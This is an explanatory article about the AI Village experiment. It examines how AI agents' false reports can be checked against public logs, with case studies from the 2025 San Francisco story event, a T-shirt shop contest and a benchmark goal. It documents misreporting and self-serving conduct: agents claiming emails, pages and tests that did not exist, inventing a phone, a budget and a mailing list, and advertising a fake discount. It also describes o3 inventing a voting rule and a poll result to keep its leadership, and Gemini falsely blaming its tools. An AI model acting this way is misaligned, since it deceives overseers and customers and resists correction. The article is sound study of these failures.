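# False reports of sent emails, finished work and organized events in the AI Village

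## The AI Village and how its agents' reports can be checked

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies work together on open-ended tasks while anyone can watch. Each agent is a language model with its own computer, which it uses by receiving an image of the screen and then clicking, typing or running a command. AI Digest, which makes explainers and demonstrations of current AI systems, started the experiment in April 2025. The nonprofit Sage runs both AI Digest and the Village, according to *AI Village*, a page from the fellowship programme MATS for people who want to study the data. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* (2026) lists the first four agents as GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Their first task was to pick a charity and raise as much money for it as they could.

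In the months that followed, agents in the Village falsely reported that they had sent emails, finished work and made arrangements for events. Language models make things up elsewhere too, but outsiders can seldom find out what really happened. AI Digest publishes a record of almost every click in the Village, so anyone willing to take the time can compare what the agents reported with what they did.

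### What the agents have and how they work

Each agent has a Linux computer with internet access, a Google Workspace account that includes Gmail, and a place in a shared group chat. *How the AI Village works* (2026), an FAQ by Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, describes the loop that runs the agents. The model receives a prompt and chooses one tool, such as clicking at certain coordinates or sending a message to the chat. The Village server carries out that choice, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt containing it. The prompt also includes the staff's description of the situation and the tools, the agent's memory file, recent chat messages, and the agent's own recent actions and thoughts.

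A model can take in only so much text at once, so every 40 actions the Village prompts the agent to note down whatever it wants to keep. The note is added to the end of the agent's memory file, and a new session begins in which the agent has the note but not the events behind it. When the file grows too long, the agent shortens it. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that this shortening keeps a conclusion such as "I verified before reporting" but drops the doubt that once went with it.

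Agents can also ask questions about the Village's history. Another model writes the answers, and Binksmith says it works from the chat transcript. An answer could therefore repeat a false announcement from the chat as fact weeks later.

The AI Village's first nine months covered 16 goals and 19 models, according to *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review by Shoshannah Tekofsky, a member of Sage's technical staff. A goal is a task that the staff set for a period of days or weeks, and each goal in 2025 ran for 20 to 80 hours. The agents worked two hours every weekday at first, three from 18 July and four from 22 October, according to the dates on AI Digest's timeline. Tekofsky counts four agents in the spring, seven in the summer and ten in the autumn. Each model has a single instance, whose memory carries over from one goal to the next.

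At first, anyone watching could write in the chat. The launch post, Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* (2025), left open whether viewers would help or hinder the agents. They did both, getting stuck agents moving again but also sending agents on random errands and occasionally trolling them. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, agents fell for a hoax about surging squirrel stocks during a merchandise-selling contest that began on 26 June 2025.

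The staff then closed the chat to viewers. Tekofsky places the closure midway through that contest, which ended in mid-July, while Binksmith says viewers were in the chat until August. The closure affects how to interpret a false report. Before it, a viewer's suggestion may have prompted an agent's announcement, and viewers could correct the agent on the spot. Afterwards, the staff could be fairly confident that an agent's strategy was its own, though people could still reach the agents by email. The agents continued to get results after the closure. With viewers in the chat, they had raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Later, nearly on their own, they recruited 39 participants for an experiment and gained 98 subscribers for a newsletter.

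By late August 2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents, with 11 more in a side Village open to humans, according to the staff post *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*. Kozobarich says the agents work eight hours a day, twice the figure in Binksmith's account of June. The staff usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for all the others. They also now require an agent to submit the recipient and text of a message for approval before contacting a real person. Replies to people who wrote first and messages to AI systems outside the Village are exempt. The large email campaigns of autumn 2025 took place under looser rules.

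### What the log can prove

The log is the public record of all this. Any visitor can view part of it on the Village website, and researchers can apply to download nearly all of it as AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*. The parts of the log differ a good deal in which claims they can confirm or refute.

| Part of the log | Approximate size | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
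| Chat messages | 123,000 | What an agent announced, and when | Whether the announcement was true |
| Computer sessions | 37,000 | Which agent used its computer, and for what stated purpose | Whether the agent achieved the purpose |
| Single steps within sessions, with screenshots | 1.14 million | What the agent clicked or typed, and what appeared on its screen | What happened on anyone else's computer |
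| Memory notes | 165,000 | What the agent wrote down for its later prompts | Whether the note was accurate |
| Chain-of-thought summaries (shortened versions of a model's reasoning before it acts) | No separate count | What reasoning the model put into words | Any reasoning it did not put into words |
| Summaries by a language model | 800 | Where to start looking | What went on inside a computer session |

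Staff date events by village day, counted from 2 April 2025 in the dataset (Binksmith gives 1 April as the start). The count includes idle weekends, so 26 June 2025 is day 86 and 27 April 2026 is day 391.

AI Digest advises researchers to "treat an agent's narration as a claim, not ground truth" and to check the screenshots. Suppose an agent writes in the chat, "Email sent to the city library, asking for the reading room on Saturday." A reader can check this by opening the computer session just before the chat message. The screenshots should show the library's address in the "To" field, a click on the Send button, and Gmail's notice that the email was sent. If the session ended with the draft still open, and the agent didn't return to it in a later session, the agent did not send the email.

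If the click is there, the reader next checks the Sent folder, where the message should be at the top and the count should have risen by one. The reader then checks the inbox for a bounce message, the automatic notice that an address does not exist. A bounce would mean that the email left the agent's account but reached nobody, so the agent's claim "email sent" would be true but "the library has our request" would be false. If no bounce arrives, the email probably got through, but only the library can tell whether anybody read it.

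The same method can confirm a true report. On Christmas Day 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed an unsolicited thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, and Pike was furious. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from data behind the Village's web page. Three times in five minutes, the agent told the chat that it had not yet sent the email. At 18:43 UTC it reported that it had, citing Gmail's notice and a rise in the Sent folder from 58 messages to 59. These details are all the agent's own account, but Pike made his copy of the email public, which is independent proof that it was sent. His copy is marked 5:43 am, which is 18:43 UTC if his clock was on Sydney summer time.

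An agent can send email only through its computer, so if no session contains the email, the agent very probably never sent it. The record has some gaps, because the download leaves out the exact prompts and AI Digest has blanked a small number of screenshots to protect personal information. DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, sends email with typed commands, so for its emails the reader has to check the commands and their output.

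Readers can also easily take the log as proof of more than it contains. Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents thought they were being gaslit and relied on their records of the search. Those records proved only that the agents had searched for the document.

### Four kinds of falsehood

In the library example, the agent reported an action it had not taken, which is the simplest kind of false report and the easiest to check. Tekofsky describes a case from the merchandise contest in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported sending outreach emails and creating landing pages on Instagram and Google for its shop, but it had done none of this.

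Sometimes an agent relies on a resource that does not exist. OpenAI's o3 insisted that it had a phone with which the team could call venues, and it also brought up a mailing list of 93 people that nobody could find. Such claims take longer to check because the reader has to show that something does not exist, and a file might be in any folder or an account under any name. The staff can check claims about equipment immediately, since they know what they gave the agents.

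Claims of finished work have to be checked differently, by opening the product and trying it. Tekofsky describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet reporting that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. Most cases are less clear, because "finished" is a loose word. If an agent reports that a web page is finished, and the page loads but its buttons don't work, one reader might call the report false and another might call it optimistic.

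Agents have also invented claims about third parties. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, declined by email to adopt a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built, but Claude Haiku 4.5 told other organizations by email that Heifer had adopted it. A reader can find the contradiction by comparing the outgoing emails with the incoming ones. For a claim like Claude Opus 4.1's that "many teachers" already used its game, there may be no incoming email to compare. A reader can then establish from the log only that the agent had no grounds for the claim, not that the claim was false.

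A single message can contain several of these, and one kind can lead to another. Tekofsky found that o3 often made up placeholder names or numbers when it could not find real ones. She guesses that the agent dropped the label "made up" as it shortened its memory file, and then treated the placeholder data as a real resource.

That possibility is a good reason to avoid the word "lie". To lie is to say what one knows to be false in order to mislead, and comparing a chat message with a screenshot can show a mismatch but not what the agent knew. The agent may have misread its screen or repeated what another agent had told it. Tekofsky declines to call the falsehoods in her post lies because nobody knows the models' true intent. "False report" is a more modest term, meaning that an agent said it did, had or received something and the log shows that it did not. A false report may still be deliberate.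 A later staff review of 109,000 reasoning summaries found some cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate and then did so.

### How far to trust the sources

Staff posts are the best accounts available, since their writers have the whole log and usually quote the messages they discuss. But the posts cover only selected events. Tekofsky offers her readers "(hilarious) examples", and Binksmith says the staff can report only a fraction of the material because there is so much of it. By the count on AI Digest's *o3*, o3 alone sent 7,357 chat messages and took 67,353 actions on its computer in its seven months in the Village. Selected examples show that something happened but not how often, and Tekofsky herself calls the Village's events existence proofs rather than controlled measurements. She adds that with one instance of each model, nobody can separate what is typical of the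 model from the effects of its accumulated memory.

Staff posts can also change after publication. In the passage Willison quoted from the post on falsehoods in December 2025, the Claude agents sent about 300 emails. In the current version, they "attempted to send" about 300, and only a few dozen reached a human. The current wording is more accurate and makes the episode look much smaller.

The stories on the goal and agent pages deserve more caution. Claude models write them, and each carries a notice that it might contain inaccuracies. AI Digest explains in its notes on the dataset's summaries that the model writing them has no access to what happens inside the computer sessions. It has the agents' announcements but not the screenshots, which makes false reports very hard to spot. This has led to errors on AI Digest's timeline. According to its summary of the summer 2025 benchmark goal,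 Claude Opus 4 raced through more than 50 benchmarks, but Tekofsky found that the agent had claimed over 50 tests and done only a fraction of them. According to the summary of the games goal, Claude Opus 4.1 probably won by finishing a game of mahjong solitaire, but Tekofsky reports that it never matched a single pair. According to the poverty summary, the charities sent no replies, but she found two, both from Heifer.

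Conclusions about motive have even weaker support. The story on AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026), by Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 made up worlds and adoption figures, and concludes that these "were not deceptive in intent", but it cites no reasoning summary for that conclusion. The same page reproduces the staff's opening message in full and several of the agents' own messages, which are better evidence than the narrative around them. In general, quoted messages are the strongest evidence, followed closely by staff posts, while the Claude-written stories are useful mainly for dates and leads.

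There are still few outside checks. Willison had no part in the project. Kozobarich watched it independently but has also written a guest post for AI Digest's blog. AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who will study the data. In June 2026, Binksmith hoped researchers would examine, among other questions, which agents over-report success the most.

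## The 2025 San Francisco event: a phone, a budget and a mailing list that did not exist

In May 2025, just after the agents finished raising money for charity, the staff let them choose their next goal. The agents wanted to write an interactive story together. The staff hinted that this was a little modest for a team of frontier models, so the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter. On 15 May Binksmith posted the combined goal in the chat, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people sat down in Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June to hear the story.

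AI Digest has published two accounts of the weeks in between. Its staff wrote the *Season 2 Recap*, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narrative on the goal page, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). The goal page also quotes several chat messages with their day and time.

Within hours of the start, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had written the whole story, *Resonance*, in the chat. At several points the audience would vote on what the hero did next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the text into Google Slides, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, made pictures for it. o3 started looking for a venue in the Bay Area and invented a budget to pay for one. In the second week, o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1 on 22 May, and Claude Opus 4 replaced o4-mini the next day.

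### A draft that nobody had opened

o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, stayed for only a few hours, but in that time it sent 103 chat messages. It asked the others for updates and then began to describe the master draft of the story. According to AI Digest's *o4-mini*, it gave the length as 4,500 words, or 8,000 with all the branches, and explained the structure in detail. It had never opened such a document, and no agent could find one. Pieces of the story lay scattered over several files.

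Binksmith publicly challenged o4-mini in the chat, writing, "I think you're making a bunch of stuff up." He added that a newcomer didn't have to know every answer, but that inventing them would confuse the viewers and the other agents. o4-mini apologized and wrote, "I shouldn't have presented assumptions as facts." It also admitted that it had no filename to give, because the agents had searched for "RESONANCE" and had not found a master draft.

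A figure like 4,500 words is convincing because people normally get one by opening the file and counting, so anyone reading the chat would have assumed that o4-mini had done so. The invented numbers later in the goal had the same effect.

This correction worked within a single session. Binksmith had only one agent to convince, o4-mini, which had arrived that day and could easily check whether it had a filename. The memory file o4-mini left behind gives its objective as consolidating "narrative fragments", so the correction seems to have reached its notes as well. o4-mini still promised the complete story by 6 June, which turned out to be two weeks after it left the Village.

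### Eight emails in 26 days

o3's budget lasted longer. Binksmith put the figure at about $2,000 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview he gave shortly after the event. That is close to the $1,984 the agents had just raised for charity, but nothing shows that o3 took the number from there. The staff had given the agents no money at all. Nor was this the agents' first imaginary means of payment, since the summary on AI Digest's timeline mentions "imaginary credit cards" in the planning of the week before. The agents went on to look at expensive venues and ranked them in spreadsheets by wheelchair access and audio-visual equipment.

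The agents emailed very few venues. According to the staff's count of emails to venues over 26 days, o3 sent one, although the venue was its main task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined a week into the search, sent four. Counted from 16 May, the goal's start date in the timeline, the 26 days end on 10 June and include 18 weekdays, or about 36 hours of running time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with a venue before learning that it cost $7,500. An agent that knew its budget was zero could have ruled the venue out before writing to it. The goal page also lists a San Francisco library, a recreation centre, a floor of the Salesforce Tower and a space at LinkedIn. Each of these required a permit, nonprofit status or more notice than the agents could give.

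Claude Opus 4 then proposed the public library in Oakland, which had a free room. According to the goal page, the library closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays and the agents had planned the event for 7 pm, so the room would not have worked even if the library had said yes. The library did not reply, and Opus 4 concluded that somebody would have to phone.

The agents could not make phone calls because they can't speak or hear, and the staff had not given them a phone. In principle an agent could connect speech software to an internet calling service, but setting that up would be a separate project. Opus 4 recognized that it couldn't make the call, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the staff to ask them to make it. o3 told the team that it was taking care of the calls.

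o3 repeated the claim on other occasions. Binksmith remembers it saying that it was on the phone with Zach, his colleague at Sage, and would report back. Larissa Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of hosting the event, that o3 insisted it had a cell phone, could call her, and could go to the park and read the story itself. Schiavo had no part in running the Village, so her account is a useful check on the staff's.

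o3 also told her that its name was Olivia Zhao. The name had begun as an open pretence. A viewer had suggested that venues were ignoring the emails as spam because the agents signed them with names like "Claude 3.7 Sonnet", so the agents picked pseudonyms. Soon they were calling o3 Olivia in their own chat, where no venue would see it.

The imaginary phone caused less trouble than it could have because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had asked for help anyway. Ten minutes after its email to the staff, a viewer offered to make the call, then noticed that the agents could book online without a phone or email. But the agents still wanted to call other venues, and they tried to open accounts with Zoom, TextNow, Google Voice and Twilio. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still trying to get into TextNow after the venue search had ended and no more calls were needed.

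The staff suspect that the search would have gone much better under one of the Claude models. The email counts partly support this, but the Claude agents' seven emails did not produce a venue either. Binksmith ended the search with an instruction to stop looking, choose a public park and not get a permit. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park. The goal page dates the instruction to 10 June, which fits the staff's 26 days. The staff also write that it came "by day 20", which fits only if that figure counts working days.

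### The vote on o3's leadership

o3 had the venue search because it had claimed it. AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* reproduces part of that agent's memory file from 21 May, which already lists o3 as the owner of venue and logistics. Binksmith says that o3 gave itself the title of "ops lead", gradually turned this into the leadership of the whole Village, and was keen to tell the other agents what to do. Around the time of the event, viewers urged the agents to hold an election.

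The agents first voted among themselves on whether to replace o3 as leader. Claude Opus 4 voted for a new leader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 announced that under the stated rules a missing vote counted for the current leader, but nobody had stated such a rule. According to Tekofsky, o3 then wrote a list of pros and cons that favoured keeping it as leader.

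Next they asked humans. Tekofsky describes a public vote that viewers had encouraged, while Binksmith remembers a survey of people who had been to the event. When viewers asked for the result, o3 announced that it had won, though it had not looked at the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. Binksmith recalls that the respondents preferred a rotating leadership. o3 gave up its position, and according to the timeline, the agents were setting up a rotating leadership in the week after the event.

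o3 had more to gain from these two inventions than an agent gains from inventing a word count, because both would have kept it in charge. They were also easy to expose, since nobody could point to the supposed rule and a teammate could open and count the 13 stored responses. The claim of 93 contacts was harder to expose because there was no list to check.

### Ninety-three contacts

With the park settled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and began promoting the event on Twitter. Then o3 brought up a mailing list of 93 people. It also mentioned its "personal alumni slack", a chat group for former classmates, which a language model does not have. The staff found no apparent reason for o3 to make up the list, though it often invented placeholder data when it could not find real data.

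o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The name was unfortunate, because "Export" suggests that somebody had taken the contacts out of an existing database. Any agent that came across the file would have seen the right title, the right number and no contents, which looks much more like lost data than like a list that never was.

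The other agents recorded the list in their memory files, and soon all four were trying to recover it. According to the goal page, they spent hours searching Google Drive for a spreadsheet of contacts, and o3 reported SHA-256 checksums for files that were not there. A SHA-256 checksum is a 64-character string calculated from a file's exact contents, so an agent that quotes one implies that it has the file. Even a genuine checksum would have proved little here, because an empty file has one too. The claim about the checksums comes only from the model-written narrative, and before anyone relies on it, o3's computer sessions should be checked for the command that would have produced them.

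Several viewers told the agents that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. On 13 June Binksmith wrote to all of the agents about what seems to have been another form of the same belief, that their sign-up form had received responses which were then lost. He told them this was categorically incorrect and explained how he thought the idea arose: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory." His message mentions neither the number 93 nor a mailing list, but the goal page includes it in the same episode, and the agents could easily have mistaken a file called an "export" for a set of form responses.

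Eventually Claude Opus 4 tried to "rebuild" the list from the addresses in its own mailbox. It had hardly written to anyone, so the rebuilt list consisted of the agents and the staff's help desk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same and added its three venue contacts. o3 later added some San Francisco-area media outlets.

Rebuilding the file could have done more lasting harm than any other step. Until then, any agent that found the file could see that it was empty. The rebuilt file held working addresses, and an agent that read it a month later could have assumed they belonged to people who had asked to hear about the event.

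After four days the agents gave up and accepted that the list had never existed. In her review of the year, Tekofsky wrote that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. This is consistent with four days at two hours a day, though the staff could have calculated the hours from the days. The whole goal took 24 weekdays, or 48 hours, so the search took about a sixth of the agents' time.

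The main search for the mailing list probably took place in the last full week before the event. The staff place it after the choice of Dolores Park on 10 June, and Binksmith's message of 13 June is consistent with that order. According to the goal page, the agents were discussing the list as early as 3 June, so o3 may have mentioned it some time before the main search began.

### Why the agents went on searching

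Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", the tendency of language models to go along with what they are told. AI Digest's figures show that this habit was strong during o3's seven months in the Village. Teammates agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests, and o3 agreed to all 51 of theirs, so they were not showing it special deference. An agent that agrees to look for a list has usually accepted that the list exists, though agreeing to do something is not quite the same as believing it.

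A tendency to agree with others explains how the belief spread better than why it survived. An agent that agrees with everyone should also have agreed with the viewers, and certainly with Binksmith.

The memory files probably account for much of the difference. Binksmith says in the interview that, at the time, an agent could add a line to its file after each chat message or computer session, and it saw the file again before every later action. An agent therefore kept seeing its note about the list until it removed the note itself, while a viewer's denial was one message in a busy chat. Agents could correct their notes when they shortened them, but all four had to do so, because an agent that kept the note could mention the list in the chat and the other three could write it down again.

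Short notes also tend to leave out the source of a claim. GPT-4.1's memory file of 21 May describes the event as "human/volunteer-run", with about 100 attendees, although there was no venue and no volunteer at that point. The agents had recorded their plan as if it were fact. If they recorded the mailing list the same way, as "93 contacts" rather than "o3 says we have 93 contacts", nothing in the file would have reminded them that o3's claim was the only evidence for the list. An agent that asked the others would have heard the same claim from each of them and might have taken this as confirmation.

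The other agents could not check o3's claims directly, because each had access only to its own computer and memory and learned about the others through the chat. Binksmith says o3 could "poison the well" by announcing that it had found something, which all the others then recorded. People routinely trust what colleagues say about their own files, so the agents' trust in o3 was not obviously sycophantic. The evidence doesn't clearly show whether they were too agreeable or reasonably trusting but badly placed to check.

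The agents also couldn't learn much from a failed search, because they were used to losing things that did exist. Pieces of the story had turned up in several documents, and o3 kept sharing truncated links that led everyone else to an error page. An agent that couldn't find the mailing list therefore had good reason to suspect Google Drive or its own searching before doubting that the list existed.

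The agents also had to work out whom to believe. The chat did not mark staff messages, although the agents had learned that Binksmith and Zach were the people who could fix things. Other visitors asked them to send emails about budgies, encouraged them to look at pictures of cats, or pressed a "Liberation protocol" on them. Claude Opus 4 once kept a record in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which it should not trust. After that experience, an agent might reasonably doubt a stranger who said its mailing list was imaginary. It had much less excuse for doubting Binksmith, and the search seems to have ended soon after his message, though AI Digest does not say why the agents changed their minds.

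The other agents' response to Gemini 2.5 Pro's pictures counts against an explanation from memory and agreement alone. Gemini made good pictures for the story in the first hours of the goal. It tried to post images in the chat as encoded text, which the chat cut off, and then successfully emailed one to all the other agents, who ignored it. Gemini gave up and forgot about the pictures, and the staff retrieved them from its hard drive after the event. Its teammates had the same memory files and were just as agreeable when they ignored the picture as when the group spent four days on a mailing list that did not exist.

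The staff say they are still exploring what makes the difference. One possibility is that o3 had given a teammate a task, which produced a file and led to a search that gave every agent something new to report and write down. Gemini's email contained no request. This explanation would fit both cases, but two cases are weak evidence.

### The gathering in Dolores Park

While the agents were looking for 93 people, a few real people were signing up. Signing up was difficult because the agents made several forms that the public could not open, and viewers had to teach the agents to paste a link with Ctrl-V instead of typing it from memory. On 16 June, two days before the event, Claude Opus 4 checked the actual form and found eight responses.

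The staff had promised to send someone to film the event, but left the agents to find a host. Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes. Meanwhile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had asked on Twitter, where Schiavo saw the request and volunteered. She was working with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or suffer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered Schiavo within 15 minutes, and its email was mostly accurate. It gave the right place and time and predicted 20 to 25 people, which proved to be an excellent forecast. It also said the agents had a comprehensive guide for facilitators, with step-by-step instructions. Schiavo asked for the guide twice, and she notes that it never appeared. Sonnet may have had a draft, but from her side this was another document that an agent had announced and could not produce, this time the agent that had corrected o3's vote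 count.

On the day of the event, the agents came online at 6 pm, an hour before the reading. At 6:08 Schiavo received the slides, two posters and a QR code that did not work. According to the staff's account, Opus 4 had used the wrong file to make the code, and the poster o3 made was a solid block of yellow. Schiavo began to read at 7:05. After the first vote, the story jumped to a section that made no sense, so she asked for help in the Village chat, and the agents edited the slides while the audience waited.

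Afterwards the agents wanted to thank her with food, and she asked for cheese pizza. They tried one delivery site after another but had no credit card. At that moment a man from a nearby running group offered the audience some cheese pizzas that his group could not finish. An attendee later told Opus 4 in the chat that it had not ordered anything. The message was helpful because an agent with only a record of trying to order pizza, followed by news that pizza had arrived, might well have concluded that it had ordered the pizza.

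AI Digest's two accounts disagree about several details. Other evidence settles most of them, usually in the staff's favour.

| Point | AI Digest's staff recap | AI Digest's goal page | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of o4-mini | No date | Day 48 (19 May) | 22 May on the timeline and on the agent's own page |
| Arrival of Claude Opus 4 | No date | Day 51 (22 May) | 23 May on the timeline |
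| Search for the 93 contacts | After the choice of the park | Day 63 (3 June), before the choice of the park | Binksmith's message about lost sign-ups, 13 June |
| Schiavo's offer to host | After the search for the list | Day 76 (16 June) | 17 June, according to Schiavo |
| Attendance | 23 | About 25 | "20-odd" and "25 or so", according to Schiavo |
| Pizzas | Three | Two | Three, according to Schiavo; two, according to an attendee in the chat |

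Binksmith's interview and Tekofsky's review of the year also give 23 attendees, the only exact count. In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky credits Claude Opus 4 with setting up much of the event. It is less clear how the audience heard about it. Schiavo already knew most of the people who came, many of whom were interested in AI safety, and one person told her they had flown in from Austin, Texas. Some may have seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tweets, and others may have come because of Schiavo.

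The agents had hoped for 100 people, and 23 came. A year later, a newer team of agents had a real budget of $1,000 and Schiavo's help for a week, and 15 people came to their event, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026).

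## Shop promotion, benchmark tests and games reported as done

Eight days after the reading in Dolores Park, the staff gave the agents a contest instead of a joint project. Each agent had to open an online merchandise shop, and the most profitable shop would win. Agents also reported their own results in two more goals that summer, which were to design and take a set of tests and to play computer games for a week. Four agents had gone looking for the invented mailing list, but in these goals hardly anybody else needed the work an agent claimed to have finished, so a false claim could go unnoticed until somebody chose to check.

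### Real and reported sales

Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro competed from 26 June to 15 July 2025, for 31 hours of running time. All four ended up with a shop on Printful, which prints T-shirts only after they are ordered. Binksmith let the agents use his details for steps where a website required a human, but the agents had no money for advertising.

On 16 July Binksmith checked the Printful accounts and posted the results, which AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces. The table's last column gives the number of orders each agent believed it had, based on Binksmith's message, Gemini's later account and AI Digest's page on the contest.

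| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Orders the agent believed it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 8 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | 0 |

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the right number. Binksmith thought that Opus 4 had misread the interface and that o3 and Gemini had not looked at their order pages lately. o3 was so sure it had sold nothing that on the last day it tried to buy something from its own shop, but the payment details did not load in time.

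Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, later wrote that Opus 4 had claimed twice its real sales, but judged this an honest misreading. According to the Claude-written story on the results page, Opus 4 mistook "(4) Orders" in the browser's title bar, which counted only active orders, for its total. That cannot fully explain the error, because counting only active orders would have made the total too low. Still, the other two agents' errors support Binksmith's judgement, because they reported fewer sales than they had while competing for the same prize.

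### A fan's email and a mystery discount

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less accurate about its marketing. According to Tekofsky, a fan emailed the agent to point out that the outreach emails and the Instagram and Google landing pages it had reported did not exist. After the chat closed, viewers could correct an agent only by email.

AI Digest's page on the contest has a slightly different version, in which Sonnet did send emails, but they bounced because the address was at "influencer.jp", which was not a real domain. If the emails did bounce, the fan was wrong on that point. But the two versions may concern different emails, and checking Sonnet's Sent folder would settle the question. The same page mentions a Google Ads campaign that never launched. The agent had no money for advertising.

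Opus 4 also made a false claim to customers in its marketing. It had discovered Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish an article without confirming an email address, and published more than 25 articles there to promote its shop. Some of them advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5% that customers supposedly got at the checkout. o3 went through Opus 4's checkout, found no discount and published an article titled "No, Opus Doesn't Have a 38.5% Discount". o3, which had invented the 93 contacts, was thus able to check a claim when a rival made it, though this check only required visiting the shop.

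Opus 4 may have had some basis for the discount, since AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* mentions that the model had noticed odd prices. However, the profile is a story written by Claude, and it does not explain how Opus 4 got from odd prices to the 38.5% figure.

The shops were also less finished than the agents thought. When the staff reopened the chat on 16 July, viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. One viewer had bought a shirt in XS, the only size available, and could not wear it. The agents had not understood that they had to click each size separately when setting up a product. Opus 4 then thought it had added all the sizes, until a viewer told it that the shirt now came only in 5XL. Any of the agents could have found the problem by visiting its own shop and checking which sizes were on sale.

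### Gemini 2.5 Pro's broken computer

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite kind of false report. It said it could not work and blamed software faults for what were mostly its own mistakes.

After the contest, the staff let Gemini 2.5 Pro write about its experience and added corrections where it was wrong. In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the agent described about two weeks of system failures. It wrote that Printful's "Publish" button did not respond, that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue, that its home folder became inaccessible, and that its terminal, browser and email then failed one after another. The staff explained in a note that Gemini tends to misclick and fill in forms incorrectly and then blame the system, but they acknowledged that its terminal did have a real fault at one point.

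On 9 July Gemini published a plea for help on Telegraph. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* quotes part of it, in which Gemini blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and called itself "completely isolated". But Gemini had already emailed the staff's help desk and received a reply, which it ignored.

The next day, Larissa Schiavo, who had hosted the reading in the park, and Binksmith's colleague Zak stepped in. Zak found that Gemini was misusing a tool that looks up the coordinates of a button or field on the screen, so it was clicking in the wrong places. They restarted the system, and Gemini went back to work.

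Gemini remembered what followed as going much worse than it did, according to the staff's corrections. It recalled having only a day left to list its one T-shirt, which showed a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print, and listing it on a rival service, Redbubble. In fact, Gemini's Printful shop had opened 13 days before the end, about a week before the plea, and the shirt went up with five days left. As far as the staff know, its attempt on Redbubble failed. "I thought my store was a ghost town," Gemini wrote about learning of its four sales.

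The Claude-written story on AI Digest's contest page contains three errors: that Gemini never listed a product, that o3 made no sales, and that Opus 4 received 40 orders. Each error matches what the agent itself believed, so the story understates the results of Gemini and o3 and overstates those of Opus 4. A reader who corrects such stories only for boasting will miss the errors that understate an agent's results.

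Gemini logged each supposed bug in its memory file, and Tekofsky suggests that reading this list could have made it more likely to mistake its next misclick for another bug. She leaves open whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same habit. Gemini's complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

The staff tried to break the habit by changing what the agent remembered. When Gemini reported in the next goal that new bugs had stopped it from reporting the old ones, Binksmith told it to assume that it was making mistakes. Binksmith writes that Gemini performed better for a while, as long as it kept the instruction to "assume operator error" at the top of its memory file. Gemini lost the instruction as it rewrote and shortened the file over the following weeks, and it began seeing bugs everywhere again. The improvement is decent evidence that the memory file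 mattered, but the relapse is harder to interpret because the file could still have contained many old complaints after the instruction was gone.

A year later the belief returned in a more elaborate form. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which Gemini claimed "irrefutable proof" that an intelligent adversary was working against it through the system. On 22 June 2026 the staff made helping Gemini the goal for all the other agents, who persuaded it to drop the belief in nine minutes. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the agent ran some basic network tests, found that the results contradicted its theory and withdrew it. The recovery did not last, and AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes the agent reporting in November 2026 that a project's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceding that it had tested them badly.

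A claim that a working "Publish" button is broken is as false as a claim that an unsent email has gone out. Such reports are easy to excuse as modesty or bad luck because the agent gains nothing by them, but somebody has to spend time investigating each one. The one real fault in Gemini's terminal was hidden among reports of many that did not exist.

### Fifty finished tests

The same four agents worked on the benchmark goal for 79 hours between 18 July and 12 August. A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI systems. The agents had to design one for the pursuit of open-ended goals and then test themselves on it. They therefore set the tasks, did them and decided whether they had succeeded.

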